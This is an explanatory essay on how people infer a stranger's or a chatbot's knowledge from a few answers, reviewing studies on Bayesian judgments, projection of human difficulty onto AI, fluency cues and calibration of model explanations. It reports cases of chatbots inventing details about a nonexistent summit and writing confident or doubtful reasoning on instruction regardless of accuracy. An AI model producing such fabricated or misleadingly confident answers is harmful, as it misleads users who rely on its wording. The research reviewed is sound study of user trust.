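Mercier and colleagues use a more general model than the party example, which had only two kinds of guest. In their model, a person's competence, θ, can take any value, and the difficulty of a question, β, lies on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is Φ((θ − β)/ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and ε sets how much luck matters. Someone whose competence equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance rises as competence moves above difficulty.

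The listener starts with a bell-shaped spread of beliefs about the stranger's competence. After an answer, she multiplies the weight she gives to each level of competence by the chance that someone at that level would have given such an answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, which we used with two levels in the party calculation. To predict the next answer, she averages the chance of success over all levels, using the new weights.

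Mercier and colleagues compared this model with two simpler rules that people might follow, both of which ignore luck. Under the "threshold" rule, a right answer proves that the stranger's competence is at least as high as the question's difficulty, and every level above that is equally likely. Under the "anchor" rule, people place the stranger's competence a fixed step above the difficulty of a question he got right, or below that of one he got wrong, and predict that he will correctly answer every question up to that level.

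The Bayesian model explained 90% of the variation in the average predictions of Dubourg's participants, compared with 59% for the threshold rule and 39% for the anchor rule. It has more adjustable parameters than either rule, but it still performed much better after a statistical penalty for them. In a second study, with 772 new participants, some of the strangers got the first question wrong. The model explained 89% of the variation, and the two rules explained 36% and 56%. Participants' average predictions were also close to how real people had done, and slightly closer after a wrong answer than after a right one. Mercier and colleagues claim only that people's judgments resemble the results of the calculation, not that anyone carries it out in their head.

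A third study looked at how people gather evidence. After learning how a stranger had done on one question, 296 participants chose which of six further questions would reveal most about what the stranger knew. In the model, the best question is usually one that the stranger has about an even chance of getting right, since either result is then informative. Participants favoured the more informative questions, but only moderately. The simple rule of picking a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer fitted their choices marginally better than the full model. This rule doesn't fully explain their choices, because participants also picked harder questions when the first question had been hard, whether or not the stranger had got it right.

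People therefore seem better at interpreting an answer than at choosing what to ask. None of the three studies tested whether these judgments affect whom people go to for advice.

### When nobody says which answers are right

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants whether the stranger had answered correctly. The woman with the blood pressure tablets isn't told this and must judge from the reply itself. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) studied a situation more like hers in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*.

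One hundred people, the informants, described pictures on subjects such as basketball, famous authors and classic rock, and took a 30-question quiz on each subject. Another 160 people, the evaluators, read two informants' descriptions of the same pictures and judged which informant had done better on the quiz. Evaluators were right 65% of the time after reading one description from each informant, and 74% after reading twelve. Guessing would have given 50%. Even someone who knew both informants' scores on half of the quiz could have predicted the winner of the other half only 79% of the time, so 74% is close to the most anyone could expect.

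The best clue was specific detail. A typical description was seven words long, and there was no clear evidence that knowledgeable informants wrote more. But informants who scored above 90% on the quiz made about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%. For a photograph of the novelist Stephen King, his name counts as a specific statement, but "a man with glasses" would not.

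Details can also be false. One informant correctly named Stephen King but added that he wrote *Jurassic Park*, which is by Michael Crichton. In the statistical model that Bower and colleagues fitted to the evaluators' choices, each extra true detail raised the odds of choosing an informant by about 38%. Each extra false detail raised them by about 15% if the evaluator had scored 50% on the quiz, and made almost no difference if the evaluator had scored 90%. False details were in fact almost worthless as a sign of knowledge, so the well-informed evaluators were about right and the poorly informed ones gave false details too much credit.

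This mistake did little harm, since only about 14% of the specific statements were false. The informants also had no reason to bluff, because Bower and colleagues had told them to describe a picture in general terms if they knew nothing specific about it. Counting details would be a much worse way to judge the knowledge of people who make them up.

### What the inference depends on

One good answer from a stranger is evidence of wider knowledge only if people who do well on one question tend to do well on others, the same questions are hard for everyone, and the stranger answered from their own knowledge. People don't always meet these conditions, and a language model may not either.

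Knowing something about a subject predicts other knowledge of that subject much better than it predicts knowledge of other subjects. Dubourg and colleagues found that knowledge was more strongly nested within themes than across them in a large Spanish dataset from *The predictors of general knowledge* (Buades-Sitjar, Boada and colleagues, 2021), in which each person answered 60 general knowledge questions. A stranger who knows about Ceres may therefore know little about American history. The 2025 experiment couldn't show whether people allow for this, because each participant judged only one theme. People may well give a stranger who impresses them on one subject too much credit on others.

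The order of difficulty can also differ from person to person. A pharmacist who trained abroad may know exactly how ibuprofen affects the kidneys but not recognise a brand name that every local shopper knows. A customer who asked about the brand would treat the pharmacist like the guest who missed the common question and put the chance that she is well informed at about 11%. Dubourg and colleagues mention savants, who may have very rare knowledge but lack more common knowledge, and social circles where people look down on common knowledge such as celebrity gossip.

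Looking up the answer weakens the inference more. Suppose half of the well-informed guests and half of the poorly informed ones have just checked the rare question on their phones and are sure to get it right. The success rate on that question is then 80% among the well informed and 52.5% among the poorly informed. A right answer raises the chance that a stranger is well informed from 50% to only about 60%, instead of 92%, and his expected success on the common question from 78% to 81%. Bower and colleagues guarded against this by warning informants who left the page and removing them after three warnings. A listener at a party can't do that, and Dubourg and colleagues point out that it has become easier to pick up rare facts without learning the basics.

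A stranger can mislead a listener even without a phone, by choosing what to talk about. In the experiments, the researchers picked the question at random. Suppose instead that guests choose the topic, and that anyone who knows at least one of 20 rare facts brings it up. If a poorly informed guest has an independent 5% chance of knowing each fact, about 64% of poorly informed guests will mention one, as will nearly all well-informed guests. Hearing a rare fact then raises the chance that the speaker is well informed to only about 61%. The listener would learn more by asking about a rare fact she chose herself.

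## Judging a language model from a few test questions

The woman with the blood pressure tablets can follow that advice more easily than a listener at a party can. She can ask the chatbot a few questions about medicines to which she already knows the answers. If it gets them right, she will probably be more willing to believe what it says about ibuprofen. Whether she should be depends on whether a language model that answers some questions on a subject correctly is likely to answer others correctly, as a person would be.

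### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's beliefs about whether it will get another right. They call the rule people follow in revising these beliefs the human generalization function.

In the survey, each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. The participant then saw how a model had done on a second question and could change the estimate for the first. The survey named no particular model. The questions covered 79 tasks from two collections that developers use for testing, one on school and professional subjects and the other made up of problems that tend to be hard for models.

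In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimate, which is sensible because a right answer about a television sitcom is hardly evidence about arithmetic. But random pairs would have given the researchers very few changes of mind to study. So after each stage of the survey, they trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. The final 18,972 examples therefore contain far more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.

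BERT became fairly good at predicting which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the language model being judged had answered the earlier question correctly. So people generalize in a consistent way that depends partly on what the questions are about.

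People changed their beliefs about the model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, similar to the pattern in the survey. Difficulty seemed to matter too. BERT predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would not change whether people expected the model to answer a hard chemistry question correctly, but that a wrong answer might well do so. One participant gave the reason "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

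People seem to be better at predicting whether an answer will be right when a person is answering. In a small comparison, Vafa and colleagues used only school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles, and told participants that the answers came from people and AI systems without saying which was which. When participants were confident that an answer would be right, human answers were right more often than model answers, and when they expected a wrong answer, human answers were wrong more often. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article about the study, reports the contrast as if it were a main result, but the human answers came from just 15 people. In the same article, Rambachan attributes the contrast to models' lack of humanlike patterns of expertise, and hopes that users may improve with practice.

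### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails everything else. Model B also answers every arithmetic question correctly and can do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. B is right whenever A is right, so it does at least as well on any fixed test.

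Suppose a user tries both models. She correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic, but after B does some advanced calculus for her, she concludes that it can do mathematics. If she has ten questions of each of the three kinds, she gives A the ten arithmetic questions and it gets them all right. She gives B all thirty, and it gets twenty right and ten wrong. On the questions she chose to give each model, the better model's success rate is 67% and the worse model's is 100%.

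Whether she is worse off depends on the stakes. If a right answer gains her one unit and a wrong one loses her L units, A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 20 − 10L. B is still the better choice when L is less than 1. If L is 3, she gains 10 with A and loses 10 with B. If she had known about the gap in B's abilities, she could have had twenty right answers and no wrong ones.

To find out whether real models cause this trouble, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them. For each new question, b is the probability a user gives to the model answering correctly. The model earns b points if it answers correctly and α(1 − b) if it doesn't, so a wrong answer earns more when the user was doubtful. The number α sets how much wrong answers count, as the loss L did earlier, so each α corresponds to an acceptance threshold of α/(1 + α). The final score is the model's total divided by the highest total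 it could have earned, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2, large version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and 90%, but the worst at 99%, where Alpaca had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

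The table is weak evidence for that. The gap at 99% is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers also calculated it from beliefs that BERT predicted, not beliefs that people reported.

At a 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is very nearly users' average doubt about the questions the model failed. Users were estimated to give GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca one or two points less. Because the researchers divide by the highest possible total, a model gets almost no credit for failing less often. If one model fails 100 of 500 questions while users are 62% confident, and another fails 250 while they are 61% confident, the second gets the better score, although its users would believe many more wrong answers. The result therefore means that users doubted GPT-4 very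 slightly less on the questions it failed, which doesn't imply that they would be safer with Alpaca.

One likely reason for the difference is that a better model more often gets the trial question right, which raises people's confidence in it on every other task, including those it can't do.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion from a purely mathematical model of a worker who shares projects with an AI system. If the worker judges the system correctly, a more capable system always raises their joint output. If the worker overrates it, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable system lowers joint output. If the worker underrates it, joint output still rises as the system improves, but more slowly.

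### Problems that are hard for people and not for ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, think people generalize as they do because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for an AI system. They call this human projection.

Their model starts from the idea in the party example, that a person's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a right answer. They also assume that the difficulty a user imagines a problem has for the AI system is λ times its difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times its actual difficulty for the system. The user doesn't project at all if λ is 0, and judges the system exactly as she would judge a person if λ is 1. So successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones should change a projecting user's opinion of the system most, as they would change the party listener's opinion of a person.

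To test this, the researchers needed problems whose difficulty for people was unrelated to their difficulty for a machine. They took 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test and measured human difficulty as the share of adult participants who got each one wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right and failed roughly one in five at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest.

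The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Another 222 predicted a random person's answers, and their estimates fell from about 85% to 30%. Projection onto ChatGPT looks weaker because the estimates for it fell only half as steeply, but part of the reason may be that people think machines are good at mathematics. Among those who predicted people's answers, the most optimistic tenth gave estimates that fell almost as gradually as the ChatGPT group's.

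On average, participants predicted an 80% success rate for ChatGPT, two points below its actual rate, so by the simplest measure they were very well calibrated. But they were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones, so a participant who used these estimates to decide which problems to give ChatGPT would have avoided many that it could solve.

Next, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their estimate for another. As the theory predicts, a success raised their estimates more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Difficulty seemed to matter more after a success. According to the slopes Dreyfuss and Raux fitted, an 80-point gap in human difficulty made a difference of about 13 points to their estimates after a success and only 6 after a failure.

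Projection also occurs when a question has no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict the choices that GPT-4o would make for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individuals tended to predict whatever they had chosen themselves. People with more experience of such systems were no more accurate, which suggests that practice may not reduce projection.

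### One ability or many

A user who learns that an AI system is good at geography may assume that it is also good at mathematics, which she wouldn't usually assume about a stranger. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Without any feedback, they expected the AI system to beat them by 3.0 points on average and the other person to beat them by 0.8.

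Other participants learned the true scores after each set. They still expected the AI system's abilities in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's would, although the two were in fact about equally uneven. They did notice some of the system's strengths and weaknesses, since a statistical model with four separate abilities fitted their estimates better than a model with one. But after 16 sets, their estimates for each subject were still too close to the system's overall average.

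The "AI system" in this experiment was a language model that Kelly and colleagues chose separately for each subject, so that its scores would match those of the human partners. The bias they found is therefore about how uneven abilities can be, and the size of the error might differ for a single commercial chatbot.

If people think that a system has one general ability, they may use it for everything or for nothing. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that people tend to decide that a language model simply can or cannot do something. Dreyfuss and Raux show why projecting human difficulty onto an AI system should lead to all-or-nothing use. In their model, someone who fully projects never settles on using the system for only hard tasks or only easy ones. If it outdoes people on hard tasks, for example, this person concludes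 that it is more able than people and must therefore outdo them on easy tasks too.

The experiment tested this with two kinds of problems. People got 78% of the easy kind right and 23% of the hard kind, while the AI system got 66% of both. In each of 60 rounds, a participant gave a problem to a person or to the system and saw whether the answer was right. At the end, the participant chose who should do ten problems of each kind. For half of the participants, the system was "Morgan", with a human-like logo, answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and descriptions in the active voice. For the others, it was a "black box" without these features.

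With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI system both kinds of problem, compared with 15% with the black box. The best choice was to give it only the hard problems, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box. Participants expected less of the black box from the start, which explains part of the difference, but the difference in how many gave the system both kinds of problem remained after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for these expectations.

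That experiment had only 117 participants. In an earlier version with 309, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux suspect that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the second version they labelled the two kinds as grade school and high school problems. If this suspicion is right, a plainer presentation helps users only when they know what the alternative to the system is good at. Giving the system everything was also a small mistake here, since it would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best split and 10.1 for giving everything to people. The mistake would be more serious if the system were much worse than people at the easy tasks.

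### Mistakes that no person would make

Unlike mathematics problems, most questions that people ask chatbots have no clear order of difficulty, so Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey compares each question with a library of questions and answers that people have checked, and shows the answer that matches most closely. When it fails, it typically gives good advice about something else.

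Some of these failures are stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. Advice on brands of baby food is just as useless and much odder. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real answers like these, which other parents had rated as equally useless, but with one a more understandable mistake than the other. They showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones, and varied only how strange the useless ones were.

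Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more after the stranger errors than after the understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen the stranger errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it.

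Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange mismatch only shows that it measures similarity differently from people. They are probably right about Dewey's quality. But a parent has less reason to expect that rewording the question will help after getting an answer about baby food than after getting a nearly relevant one, so some of the lost enthusiasm may have been reasonable.

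A more recent experiment found much less sign of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. More failures led to lower bids, from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 for those who saw failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

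This need not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, who also found that human difficulty mattered least after a failure. The new diagrams also ranged from simple to complex, so a participant who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for the complex ones without changing the average. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, Anthis and colleagues did find a clear effect after five failures, though they hadn't planned that analysis. The researchers suggest that people can accept a tool with strengths and weaknesses unlike a person's as long as they can tell what these are. For example, people trust a calculator with sums even though it can't hold a conversation.

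### The rare fact again

A party guest who answers a rare question correctly is probably well informed, and would probably get a common question right too. Users can't draw the same inference about a system whose accuracy doesn't depend on how hard people find a question, as ChatGPT's didn't on the mathematics problems.

Suppose half of all chatbots are good and get 90% of questions right, and the other half are poor and get 60% right, regardless of how many people know the answer. A user who picks a chatbot at random can expect it to get 75% of questions right. If it then correctly answers a question few people can answer, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 60%, because 90 of 100 good chatbots would have answered correctly, compared with 60 of 100 poor ones, and 90/150 is 60%. Its expected success rate on the next question is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. A right answer to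 a question many people can answer would have the same effect.

| What happened | Guest at the party: expected success on the other question | Indifferent system: expected success on the other question |
|---|---|---|
| Rare question right | 92% | 78% |
| Rare question wrong | 70% | 66% |
| Common question right | 39% | 78% |
| Common question wrong | 11% | 66% |

A user who treats this system like a guest makes her largest error after it fails a common question. She then expects it to get only 11% of rare questions right, when it would get 66%. After it answers a rare question correctly, she overestimates it, expecting it to get 92% of common questions right when it would get 78%.

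She can still learn about the system by asking questions, but she needs to ask more of them. After one right answer to the rare question, the guest was 92% likely to be well informed. She would need six right answers in a row to be as confident that her chatbot is a good one, provided that its failures are independent.

Judging a language model from a few test questions assumes that the user knows which questions belong together. People group questions that look similar to them, but a model may not treat those questions alike. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, the large version of Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer would be playing after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identically worded problem about the same three players.

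### The letters in "strawberry"

The best-known test question may be how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". ChatGPT got this wrong after it had already passed an exam from a business school course, as Dreyfuss and Raux point out. Researchers often call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", because the line between what a system can and can't do runs in and out in unexpected places. Language models have trouble counting letters because they take in text as chunks that often contain several letters, rather than letter by letter.

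When a system miscounts the letters in a short word, the cause has to do with spelling, and there is no particular reason why it should affect the system's answers about drugs. But we would doubt that a person who couldn't count those letters could explain what a drug does to the kidneys, and a reader who has just seen such a failure shared online may likewise conclude that the system can't be trusted with anything.

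Readers are also likely to see failures because people share what surprises them. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a system one easy question. If it gets 99.9% of such questions right, about ten people will see it fail. If it gets 99% right, about a hundred will. Either way, there are plenty of failures for someone to post, so a reader who sees one learns almost nothing about whether the system is 99% or 99.9% accurate. Like the listener at the party, she would learn more from a question she chose herself.

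Once a test is famous, passing it becomes weak evidence too. The right answer may appear many times in the next model's training data, and developers have a strong reason to work on a widely mocked failure. Someone who wants to know whether a system can count letters would learn more by asking about a word that isn't part of a well-known test.

The "strawberry" question shows that a system can pass a hard examination and still fail at something a child can do. This single example is enough to refute the assumption that a system that passes hard tests will also pass easy ones.

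### Whether newer models fail where people fail

Vafa, Dreyfuss, Kelly and their colleagues tested only models from before 2025, and Dreyfuss and Raux warn against reading their figures as a description of the latest systems. If newer models do make more errors on the questions that people find harder, judging a chatbot like a person is less of a mistake than it was.

The most direct evidence comes from Dutch word puzzles. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. "Advocaat", for example, is a football coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three people attempted each puzzle, and so did a range of models without internet access.

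| Model | Puzzles that no person solved | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on the puzzles that people found harder. GPT-4o failed about three times as often on the puzzles that no person solved as on those that everyone solved, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the ratio was nearly six. GPT-5.6 Sol still solved most of the puzzles that no person solved, so human failure on a puzzle is a poor predictor that the model will fail too, though it does help show where the model's errors are more likely.

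But GPT-4o already showed the pattern in 2024, so newer models can't be the only reason for the contrast with the mathematics problems. The type of question must matter as well. Van Noord and Voors found that puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both people and models, and the mathematics problems may have had no similar feature that affected difficulty for both.

Other recent studies found that people and models only partly match in what they find difficult. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of language task and language, and found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between their performance. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, so there was no sign that stronger models were becoming more like people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that sentence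 structures that are hard for readers are also hard for models, though how closely the two match depends on the structure.

Human agreement on an answer does not always predict whether a model will do well. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people think and feel. On most tasks, the models' accuracy was close to how often two human experts agreed on the answers. On some, the experts always agreed but the models averaged below 30%. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which combined studies of models that mark children's short answers, found that models did not reliably do worse on items where human markers disagreed. It advises schools to avoid "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

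A question can also be hard for a model for reasons that don't affect people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compared the two on Japanese quiz questions. When the answer had no Wikipedia entry, the models' success rate dropped sharply, while that of human contestants hardly changed. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models go wrong on facts that seldom appear in their training text. Few people know about Ceres, but a great deal of text describes it. Everyone on a street may know which day the pharmacist takes off, but perhaps nobody has written it down. A user who wants a demanding test question should look for a fact that rarely appears in writing, though she can't always tell which facts those are.

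It also seems unsafe to rely on language models to judge which questions are hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), larger models agreed more with one another about which exam questions were hard, but their shared view differed from how students had done.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how AI systems generalize from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". That is too strong for the word puzzles but about right for some of the tasks in *CogToM*. Users' intuitions seem to work best when a question is hard for people and models for the same reason, such as a rare word, and worst when models struggle with something that people do without effort.

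The puzzle results provide real success rates for another version of the party calculation. Suppose a user knows that her chatbot is equally likely to run on GPT-4o or GPT-5.6 Sol, and she gives it a single puzzle.

| What the chatbot did | Chance that it is the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Solved a puzzle that no person solved | 70% |
| Failed a puzzle that no person solved | 29% |
| Solved a puzzle that all three people solved | 55% |
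| Failed a puzzle that all three people solved | 18% |

The effects go in the same direction as for the guest at the party, but they are weaker. So on questions of this kind, the user would be right to reason about the model as she does about people, as long as she drew weaker conclusions.

A lay user can only test a model with questions whose answers she knows. These are mostly common questions, which a strong model and a mediocre one will both usually get right. Seeing a model solve four easy puzzles in a row would teach her about as much as seeing it solve one hard puzzle, but she couldn't mark the hard one herself.

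## Judging by how the answer sounds

When the woman with the blood pressure tablets can't tell whether an answer is correct, she can judge it by its wording. The reply about ibuprofen is well organised, describes what happens in the kidneys, gives reasons and doesn't hedge. If a pharmacist talked like that, most customers would think he knew his subject, and they would usually be right.

### What readers respond to

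Fluency is how easily people can read and follow a text. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, review older experiments in which people judged statements truer when the font was easier to read, and aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed, though neither font nor rhyme affects whether a claim is true. They also describe a study in which readers found scientists more credible after reading GPT-written summaries of their papers than after reading human-written ones, largely because the GPT summaries used simpler language.

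Readers also take length and detail as signs of knowledge. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a few researchers put the same questions to four chatbots. Gemini used 1,551 words to explain the rights of delayed bus passengers and LeChat used 386, but the longer answer did not contain better information. Asked about an "AI & Democracy Summit" that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and supplied credible references on related topics. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted some well-formed wrong answers. The study only illustrates the problem, because just three evaluators rated the answers.

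Specific detail was a good clue to what Bower and colleagues' informants knew, but a language model can supply detail even when it lacks the facts.

### How much of the model's confidence reaches the reader

Steyvers and colleagues compared what a model's internal figures show about an answer with what readers can tell from its wording. For each of two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, they chose 350 multiple-choice questions in ten subjects from a collection of 14,042 that runs from high school to professional level. For a third model, a small version of GPT-4o, they chose 336 short-answer trivia questions.

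Before a language model writes the next piece of text, it gives each candidate a probability. The researchers used these probabilities, which ordinary users don't see, to measure the model's internal confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the figure for the letter the model chose. The trivia questions had no fixed options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

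The researchers then told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain why. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read such explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

| Model and questions | Binned calibration error, model | Binned calibration error, readers | Chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one, model | Same chance, readers |
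|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small), trivia | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in the last column, so the readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal figures separated the same answers fairly well. Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better. Among readers of GPT-3.5's explanations, those who expected to get more than half of such questions right themselves scored 0.60 and the rest scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be luck.

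Readers were also too confident overall, but the experiment probably exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. The small GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 that readers saw. A reader who correctly believed that the model gets 85% of trivia questions right would have looked 22 points overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's own confidence figures still separated the two on those 336 questions.

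### Longer explanations, and wording that fits the model's confidence

A second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" or similar words, and was either long, short or just the bare statement. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median bare statement had nine.

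Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they rated a right answer above a wrong one was 0.54 with hundred-word explanations and 0.57 with nine-word statements without reasoning.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 pieces of reasoning by GPT-5, seven of which ended in a planted wrong conclusion. Participants rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong ones when the text was of medium length, compared with 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. Very short text may give readers too little information to catch a mistake. But each length included only two or three wrong items, so the differences may be due to the particular items rather than their length.

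In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers gave much higher ratings to explanations that opened with "I am sure" than to those that opened with "I am not sure". But the models wrote both kinds when instructed to. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose their velocity. When told to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A model can produce reasons for doubt as easily as reasons for confidence, so neither is informative unless someone ties the wording to the model's internal figures.

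The researchers simulated tying the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at 65% confidence or below, "somewhat sure" above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. In these cases, readers' chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary explanations, and their calibration error was 15 points instead of 26. The chance also rose for the other two models, to 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for the small GPT-4o.

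These figures are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the chance was 0.65 and the error 20 points, still better than with the ordinary explanations. Another experiment, with 81 people and more natural expressions of doubt, gave similar results. No participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

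In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording helped them judge which of the model's answers to doubt, but it didn't make their own choices more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

### Carrying the result to current models

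GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and the small GPT-4o are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the calibration errors in the table don't describe current chatbots. A user's calibration can improve just because the model does. Anna, who rates every answer at 80%, would be perfectly calibrated with a chatbot that gets 80% right, but she still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

Readers' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones seems more likely to persist, since it depends largely on how people read. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, a difference no bigger than that produced by a label showing high or low confidence. If the ratings followed roughly bell-shaped curves, a right answer would get a higher rating than a wrong one about 55% of the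 time.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence may not help as much today. The method works only if the model's internal confidence figures differ between right and wrong answers, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) generally found no clear difference. Models also assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The study measured confidence differently, so it may not contradict the earlier result, but developers would have to check the figures for each new model before basing any wording on them.

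### Reasons for answers that readers can't work out

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and chatbots often show users some version of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. People who can solve it may ignore the explanation, so the researchers needed problems that participants could follow but not solve. They recruited high school graduates and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

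Each of the 125 participants saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every one they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning or a summary of it, which is closer to what the largest companies show. The rest saw the answer with an explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, either arguing for the answer or giving arguments on both sides.

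| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

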